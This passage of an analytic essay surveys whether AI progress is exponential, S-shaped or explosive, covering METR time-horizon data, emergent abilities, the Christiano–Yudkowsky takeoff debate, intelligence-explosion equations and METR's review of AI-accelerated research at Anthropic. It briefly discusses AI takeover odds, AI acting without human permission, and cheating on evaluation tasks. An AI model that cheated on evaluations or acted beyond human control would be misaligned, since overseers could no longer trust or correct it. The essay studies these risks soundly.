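But SDPO is a far smaller invention than the transformer. It only improves how LLMs are trained, so even a model that had matched it would not have shown that it could replace LLMs. Hassabis's "Einstein Test", described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), is harder and comes closer to showing this. It would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The equivalent for AI research would be to train a model only on text from before 2017 and see whether it invents something as useful as the transformer.

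## What non-linear progress means and what the measurements show

Byrnes expects years of little visible progress and then a leap past human level. Supporters of scaling mostly expect steady doublings, and many sceptics expect AI to level off. All of them could call progress non-linear, since the word covers any path that isn't a straight line. Five such paths come up in the debate:

| Path | Formula or rule | What happens over time |
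|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | x = x₀ × 2^(t/T) | Every doubling takes the same time, T |
| S-curve | x = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Growth is nearly exponential at first, is fastest at the midpoint m, and stops at the ceiling K |
| Overlapping S-curves | Several S-curves with different midpoints, added or multiplied | New methods take over as older ones level off |
| Hyperbolic growth | x = C ÷ (D − t) | Every doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula goes to infinity at date D |
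| Discontinuity | size in years = gain in one step ÷ earlier gain per year | A single advance brings many years' worth of progress |

The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from exponential growth. On a logistic S-curve, the relative growth rate is r × (1 − x/K), where r is the exponential rate, x is the current level and K is the ceiling. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling therefore grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and one at 10% grows at 90% of that rate. Measurements of AI are rarely precise enough to show such a small difference. Overlapping S-curves can also look exponential for as long as new ones keep starting. Gains from pretraining seemed to shrink in 2024 and gains from reasoning training followed, which fits this pattern.

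Hyperbolic growth looks slow for longer than exponential growth, then becomes much faster. If a quantity starts at 1 and its formula goes to infinity in year 8, it reaches 2 in year 4, 4 in year 6 and 8 in year 7. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something has to end the acceleration before then. People who expect AI to follow this path usually argue that AI may speed up AI research.

The rule for discontinuities comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 analysis by a group that studies long-run trends. It measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The best chess program of 2007, for example, was a little over five years ahead of its predecessors. The rule needs an earlier trend to compare with, so AI Impacts treats cases without one separately. For instance, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of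 such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress.

### How the choice of measure changes the path

The same improvement can follow different paths depending on the scoring method. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. A strict method gives credit only if all 20 are right, while a lenient one counts the wrong tokens.

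| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Under lenient scoring, a model appears fairly good from the start and makes fewer and fewer mistakes, but under strict scoring it appears hardly able to do the task at all until it learns it.

This arithmetic is central to the dispute over emergent abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was adding and subtracting numbers of up to three digits. The smaller GPT-3 models all scored close to zero, even though their training compute differed by orders of magnitude, and scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.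 If abilities can emerge in this way, dangerous ones might too.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most emergent abilities were a "mirage" produced by the scoring. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of as right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. By choosing a harsh enough rule, they could make image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching can disguise gradual improvement.

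Schaeffer's team showed that scores can rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. But people often care about the strict score, because a program with one wrong token in twenty usually doesn't run. A smooth measure helps forecasters only if they can pick it before the ability appears.

Later work suggests that scoring explains only part of the effect. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models stayed at chance on several tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. This threshold remained with smooth scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that a model's score on multiple-choice tests depends on the probabilities it gives to the particular wrong answers on offer, and these don't change with scale in a simple way.

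Charlie Snell and colleagues found a partial solution the same year. They trained small models directly on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear in models without that extra training. In the best cases, they could make predictions for models trained with about four times as much computation. At the growth rate Genewein and colleagues report, that would give roughly a year's warning.

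Tests with a fixed set of questions can also distort how progress looks. Zvi points out that scores on them usually follow an S-curve because the questions differ less in difficulty than their designers think. A model that can answer some of them will soon answer most, and then the score levels off. This partly explains the leap on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The test was only months old, so there was no long earlier trend for calculating a discontinuity.

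### Jumps in the history of technology

When it wrote its analysis, AI Impacts had confirmed about five cases in which one advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress on a measure that people cared about. The group then widened its search to nearly forty trends, and in 2020 reported ten events each worth more than a century of earlier progress. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message from days to minutes, the first nuclear weapons, and a ceramic discovered in 1987 that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than earlier materials.

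Large jumps do happen, but ten in nearly forty trends overstates how common they are, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain one. In several of the cases, a new technology replaced one that worked on a different principle, as the telegraph replaced ships and fission replaced chemical explosives. This gives some support to people who expect a jump from a new learning principle, as in claim (c). Scaling up LLMs is more like improving an existing technology, for example by building larger ships.

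AI Impacts also examined reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that humans far outstrip other apes despite separating from them recently in evolutionary terms, so a small change in a brain may make a huge difference. A counterargument is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and our ancestors may not have been dramatically better at these than their relatives. If breeders had selected apes for scientific ability, they might have produced a long series of mediocre ape scientists. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

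Another reason to expect a jump is that intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, as Byrnes thinks. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. This counts against assuming a jump, but if Byrnes is right about the cortex, intelligence would not be a typical invention, and the record of typical inventions would be weak evidence about it.

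A third argument for a sudden jump is that a company could run millions of copies of the first AGI as soon as it had one. That is true of all software, and copying can only magnify a jump that already exists. A new audio player can spread to every computer within days, but little changes because most computers already have one that is slightly worse.

AI Impacts concluded that none of these arguments raised the odds much above the low rate for technology in general, though it called the question open. It also noted that its definition leaves out rapid progress made in small steps. If AI speeds up AI research, each step may be only slightly larger than the last, but the steps could come so quickly that they would seem like a jump to everyone living through them.

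### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated this for more than a decade. Christiano helped invent training from human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They agree that AI could become extremely powerful and dangerous, but disagree about what would happen before then.

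Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at something valuable, someone will build one that is slightly worse. Many companies are looking for profitable improvements, so they are unlikely to all miss a large one until a single project finds it. AI should therefore visibly transform the economy before it becomes uncontrollable. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* gives Christiano's test for such a "slow takeoff", which is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

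Yudkowsky answers that a smooth cause can have a sudden effect. In a nuclear pile, each atom that a neutron splits releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads to fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out, but if the figure passes one, the reaction keeps growing. He thinks intelligence may have similar thresholds, as it seems to have had in human evolution, and that companies often overlook large improvements. He also expects the economy to give little warning, because regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's effect on output small until AI could act without anyone's permission.

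Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a bet that would distinguish their views before it was too late to matter. In 2022 they published odds on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, with Christiano at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but a twofold difference in probability is weak evidence for his view. The result is also better evidence about how fast AI progressed than about whether it progressed in jumps, since DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier.

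Christiano now expects much faster progress than he used to. In November 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Asked about his record, he said "things have moved way faster than I anticipated" (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The two recent developments that most changed his mind were how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science, and METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

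He expanded on the comparison with mathematics in a series of lectures in Toronto that month. He said that AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and that machine learning might follow, although it is messier and depends more on computing power. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he saw no evidence of a slowdown within four years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives his estimate that building AI as fast as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover.

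Zvi observes that Christiano might have given nearly the same account in 2016, apart from the dates. Christiano still describes AI improving step by step, but says about ten years of progress might fit into one. His test for a slow takeoff, that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, might then fail. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and world output has lately grown by about 3%. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output doubled within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first. AI would have advanced gradually, as Christiano predicted, but with as little economic warning as Yudkowsky predicted.

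Larsen thinks "fast" and "slow" takeoff are poor concepts because they mix up several questions. Researchers can at least measure whether AI has improved in steps or jumps so far.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most tests have a highest possible score, so they can't show whether growth is exponential. In March 2025, METR proposed a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

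METR's researchers first pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. The people have about five years of experience on average. According to the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success, and ran out of time after eight hours. Models then attempt the same tasks with a generous limit on tokens, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds, making six attempts at each. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

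P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model succeeds at half of two-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can keep working. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon can also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR then put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to each task, so an employee who knew the project would often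 be faster.

### From a seven-month doubling to less than four

METR's first study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An update in early 2026, with more and longer tasks, left that long-run figure unchanged at 196 days but found faster growth in recent years. METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

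| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
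| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

METR published its newest estimates on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier ones well, since a doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February gives about 45 hours by the time OpenAI released Astra.

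These results show no discontinuity. The largest step between neighbouring models with firm estimates in 2025 and 2026 was from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, where the estimate slightly more than doubled in two and a half months. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, that step would have taken about seven and a half months. It therefore came about five months ahead of trend, compared with the ten years that AI Impacts used as its threshold for a discontinuity.

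The results do not clearly show hyperbolic growth either. The doubling time has fallen by nearly half since the early years, which doesn't fit a single exponential, but it does not seem to have kept falling. The latest update puts it at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, slightly longer than the 89 days METR found for 2024 and 2025. One change around 2024 from a slower exponential to a faster one fits about as well as continuous acceleration. Reasoning training, which began that year, is an obvious explanation for such a change.

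The time horizon could still become infinite without anything dramatic happening. People also fail more often as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate declines no faster than a person's, there may be no task length at which the model does worse than people, and a horizon defined by that comparison would be infinite. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the horizon could plausibly become infinite at a finite date, and that Claude's success rate already declines about as slowly as people's.

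*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher on Planned Obsolescence, describes another way this could happen. Nobody can sensibly divide an hour of debugging among several people, but most projects that would take one person a year consist of parts that take a few weeks each. A model that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up and keeping good records. The author expects this to work for many software projects but not all, since working out how to divide a six-month project might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring tasks by how long they take a large team. On that scale, progress might look steady even while the length of tasks measured in one person's working time rose sharply.

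### Too few long tasks, and too few people to time them

The uncertainty grows with the time horizon. After the update in early 2026, METR's set contained 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In the first study, people who ran out of time after eight hours were counted as failing the task, which makes it harder to measure how long longer tasks take.

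Small changes in the set of tasks can therefore change the results a lot. The same update raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that for a version of GPT-4 by 57%, which accounts for much of the faster growth in the updated results. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers them better overall, but they make it harder to tell how much of the change since 2023 is real.

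By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the strongest models. According to Planned Obsolescence, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. It published no horizon for some notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The November update added much longer tasks, so the estimate of a working week is more reliable than one of that length would have been in May.

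Forecasters who expected exponential growth have also been too cautious. In January 2026 one forecaster guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. About five weeks later she thought more than 100 hours was likely (*Revisiting a prediction*). November's figure of a working week falls between her two guesses.

### The S-curve fitted to the same data

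*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania, is the most direct challenge to METR's exponential trend. The paper fits an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. METR had reported that the midpoint of such a curve would lie far in the future, but the new fit puts it at June 6, 2025.

Much of this difference comes from how each side measures errors. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, so a small percentage error on a recent model outweighs any error on GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. The recent models therefore determine the curve, and over a short period their progress looked roughly like a straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does.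 On Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR's curve was fitted to minimise a different measure of error.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so this curve should level off at about four hours. METR had already estimated 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 in December, but the fit did not include that result. That estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with four hours, but the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was above five hours.

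Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which two S-curves multiply:

horizon = c₁ × base ability × (1 + c₂ × reasoning ability)

Base ability is what a model gains from pretraining and ordinary further training, and reasoning ability is what reasoning training adds. The fit put the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning ability in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also proved that, under simplified assumptions, a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows rapidly until the last midpoint and then flattens. An observer could therefore mistake a few separate inventions for a lasting exponential trend. Ge and colleagues concluded that progress would level off unless researchers made another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

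This model gives almost the same values as METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, and falls below it afterwards. Readers can check both against later results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the newest model in the data, had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025. If that horizon doubled every 196 days, it would reach about six and a half hours in early July 2026 and eight hours in early September.

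Claude Mythos Preview had passed the July value by May, since even the low end of its interval is 8.5 hours. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours, roughly five times the value on METR's old trend, and the double S-curve gave an even lower value. Changes in METR's tasks can't explain a gap of that size, because they have moved single estimates by only about half. The trend since 2024, which doubles every 89 days, was the closest of the three and would have given 27 hours from the same starting point.

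The forecast of a plateau in 2026 was wrong, but Ge and colleagues had presented it as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction. Their main warning, that an exponential's fit to past data can't show that it will continue, still stands. METR makes a similar point against S-curves. Before growth has slowed, tiny differences in the data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The later results don't rule out overlapping S-curves either. Reasoning training may have had much more left to contribute than the fit implied, or new methods may have replaced it before its gains levelled off.

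### Horizons on other kinds of work

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work of the same length. They are self-contained, and a program can score most of them, whereas employees deal with unclear goals and other people. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

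Time horizons are longest on tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for large programming tasks that need few new ideas and are easy for a computer to verify. Models do much worse when success depends on judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

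Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks are badly misleading about real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the horizon for 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. OpenAI reported success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. A rough calculation from these rates with METR's formula, using the midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October.

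Naam is therefore right about the level, since two hours is about a twentieth of the working week that METR reported. Growth was also slower, with a doubling about every five months instead of every 3.6 months, but it was still faster than METR's original trend. The real pace may be higher, because researchers probably give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, even when the tasks are the same length.

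### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on human timings. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks by assuming that each model has one overall ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Fitting all the results together puts models on a common scale, even if they never took the same tests. When a benchmark becomes too easy, a harder one can replace it, so the index avoids the ceiling of any single test. But its units are arbitrary. A straight line on the index means that models pass ever harder tests at a steady rate, and the same progress could look exponential when measured as a time horizon.

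At the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The time horizon also began to grow faster around then, so that speedup probably isn't due only to METR's choice of tasks. But the two measures are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on programming and other work with checkable answers, and companies have concentrated their reasoning training on such work.

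METR used the same index to study Anthropic and found that the line became about twice as steep again around October 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that the data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. Zvi writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed and that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step above the old trend. With the internal models included, the later points continue along a steeper line. An outsider who sees only released models may therefore mistake faster growth for a jump, or the reverse, depending on which models a company releases.

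## Whether AI research done by AI makes progress explode

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

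The loop can start long before any machine meets Good's definition. LLMs already write much of the code that trains their successors, run experiments and look for cheaper training methods. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for all such loops, including those in which people still do nearly all the work and those whose gains soon taper off. Few people now dispute that AI can help improve AI, but there is disagreement about whether each improvement makes the next one come faster.

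### The feedback equation

Models of the loop usually borrow an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε)

A is the level of AI, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and c sets the pace at the start, when A is 1. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c × A^ε, so the sign of ε decides what happens:

- If ε is zero, the growth rate stays the same and A grows exponentially.
- If ε is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises. A keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential.
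- If ε is positive, the growth rate rises with A, and A goes to infinity at the date 1 ÷ (ε × c).

With c at 0.5 a year, the three cases look like this:

| Years from the start | ε = −0.5 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When ε is 0.5, the first doubling takes 14 months and the next takes ten. Each one after that takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. But at the end of the first year, the three paths are less than 15% apart.

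The infinity at year four marks a date by which something the equation leaves out must have changed the course of growth. It isn't a prediction, and Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models believes it will happen. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has passed, and the population is still finite, because birth rates fell long before. A hyperbola can still describe growth well for a while. If AI in the example hit a limit at 1,000 times its starting level, the formula could have held until less than seven weeks before year four.

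A also has to be defined, and many recent models define it as the efficiency of software because this makes the loop easy to describe. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Even unlimited efficiency might not help an LLM with work whose quality nobody can score. Such an explosion could therefore happen without producing abilities that LeCun or Sutton consider essential.

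### What decides the sign of ε

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write ε as the difference between two numbers:

ε = λ − β

Here λ measures the returns to research effort, so doubling research labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as AI improves. If AI does all the research, research labour grows in proportion to A, and progress explodes when λ is larger than β.

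For illustration, Li and colleagues use the central estimates from a working paper by Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give ε = 0.39. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings, or a 512-fold improvement, take about 17 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 19 months.

These estimates are uncertain. One published 90% interval for the ratio of λ to β runs from 0.73 to 2.09, which allows for both explosion and slowdown. The estimate of λ is also surprisingly high, since it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, ε would be just below zero, but fixing λ at 1 might also lower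 the estimate of β from the same data.

#### Computation for experiments

Testing research ideas takes chips as well as labour. Cotra (2026) assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the two are about equally important, so the pace of discovery depends on the square root of each. Under this assumption, ten times the labour with the same chips speeds up discovery only about threefold.

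Applying the same assumption to Li and colleagues' example halves the effect of extra labour, so λ falls from 1.40 to 0.70, ε becomes −0.31, and progress no longer explodes. But more efficient software also lets experiments run on less compute. If the compute needed for every experiment fell in proportion to the rise in A, ε would return to 0.39. The true value of ε is probably between these two, because small experiments can't always replace large ones. For example, a training method that copies of Claude developed on small models brought no significant gain on one of Anthropic's production models.

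#### Work that stays human

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and the other half choosing what to try, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, she finishes a week's work in 55% of a week, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would be only twice as fast.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this kind of reasoning to Anthropic's published figures on its code output. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, a team that spends half its time on each can use at most twice as much code as before, however fast it writes code. When code output rises by much more than that, either the other work has become faster too or the extra code contributes less to research. One example in the discussion of Kwa's analysis is a company that can now test more product ideas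 at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

The limit on the speedup rises steeply as the human share of the work shrinks. If AI does half the work instantly, the speedup is at most 2, but at 90% it is 10 and at 99% it is 100. Automating the last few tasks raises the limit more than automating all the earlier ones. Research can also accelerate a great deal before AI does all of it. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked this possibility.

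A company could also slow the loop on purpose by assigning some of its AI workforce to safety or other work. By Li and colleagues' formula, keeping half of the workforce on such work would make the explosion take 2.6 times as long to arrive but wouldn't prevent it. To turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, the company would have to divert a larger share as AI became more capable, reaching 47% at ten times today's capability and 85% at a thousand times.

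### A minimum time for each improvement

The equation treats progress as continuous, but an improved model can't help with research until somebody has built it. Ord uses "generation time" for the time one loop takes. It may be seconds for a change to a harness, months for a better pretraining method and decades for a new kind of chipmaking machine. Quick loops alone are not enough to make progress explode, because a fixed model that keeps redesigning its harness will soon run out of useful changes.

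In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI takes over the research that keeps doubling the speed of computers. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four still take three years and nine months in total, but after that speed doubles every three months, reaching 32 times the starting level after four years and 512 times after five. This growth is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite.

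Ord proves that A can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Any minimum generation time rules this out, however large the gain from each generation. Li and colleagues get a similar result from a different model, in which research labour depends on the AI that existed a fixed time earlier. With a delay of three months and their central values, A stays finite, but in the long run its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. A tenfold total gain would become hundredfold after about half a year, and ten-thousandfold after another half a year.

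Ord thinks it more plausible that each trip around the loop improves AI by a roughly constant percentage. Progress would then go through four phases:

1. **Human pace.** People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, the loop gets shorter, and the growth rate rises.
3. **Machine pace.** The loop can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
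4. **Saturation.** AI approaches some limit, and the curve flattens into the top of an S-curve.

Monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% do not lead to infinity in a finite time, even if they keep rising in the same way, but data from during the acceleration could easily be mistaken for a hyperbola. The limit in the last phase might also be far below the best possible intelligence. It could come from the chips, the training data, the learning method or a flaw in the AI that started the process. If LLMs lack something that AGI needs and cannot invent it, the loop could run very fast and still level off short of AGI.

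None of this makes the loop safe. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and then no faster, companies would fit a decade of progress into each year. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reasoning training.

### How early an explosion would show

Real improvements come irregularly, so Li and colleagues let them arrive at random, more often on average as AI gets better. Whether an explosion happens in their model still depends only on whether λ exceeds β, but the randomness makes its date much less certain. If every improvement doubles A and the central values are right, the expected wait is 19 months, with a 90% chance that the actual wait is between about 10 and 32 months.

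The relative uncertainty does not shrink as the explosion approaches. At any point, the remaining wait is likely to be 2.1 to 7.1 times as long as the next doubling is expected to take. A government that wanted to be 95% sure of finishing a 12-month response in time would have to start while the next doubling was still expected to take at least 5.6 months. In the example, the first doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, so the government would already be late at the outset.

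Those figures assume that ε is known. When Li and colleagues let it vary to match the published interval, the chance of an explosion was 74%. If an explosion happened, the median wait was about 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years. They offer these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as forecasts.

They also ask how many improvements someone must observe to distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth with a 5% chance of error. They assume the observer sees each improvement and knows both the original pace and how strong the acceleration would be. Even with these advantages, the answer depends heavily on how lumpy progress is. I applied their approximate formula to two cases.

 

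| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Share of the expected wait that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles A | about 8 | about 12%, or two months |
| Raises A by 1% | about 130 | about 60%, or ten months |

Many small improvements thus give much earlier warning than a few large ones. Detection is harder in practice because observers see only occasional model releases, don't know the baseline exactly and can't be sure that the underlying equation is right. Ord adds that, without strong assumptions, no measurement over a limited period can show whether A will reach infinity, because that depends on the whole future path, and growth may later slow down or speed up.

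### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, found that progress there on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025.

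The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The difference may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

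METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

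Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

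The result surprised some specialists. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

#### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better software and more training computation. If only software progress has accelerated, it must be two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. In her model, discovery depends on the square root of labour, so this requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about ten times. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day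 that passes outside.

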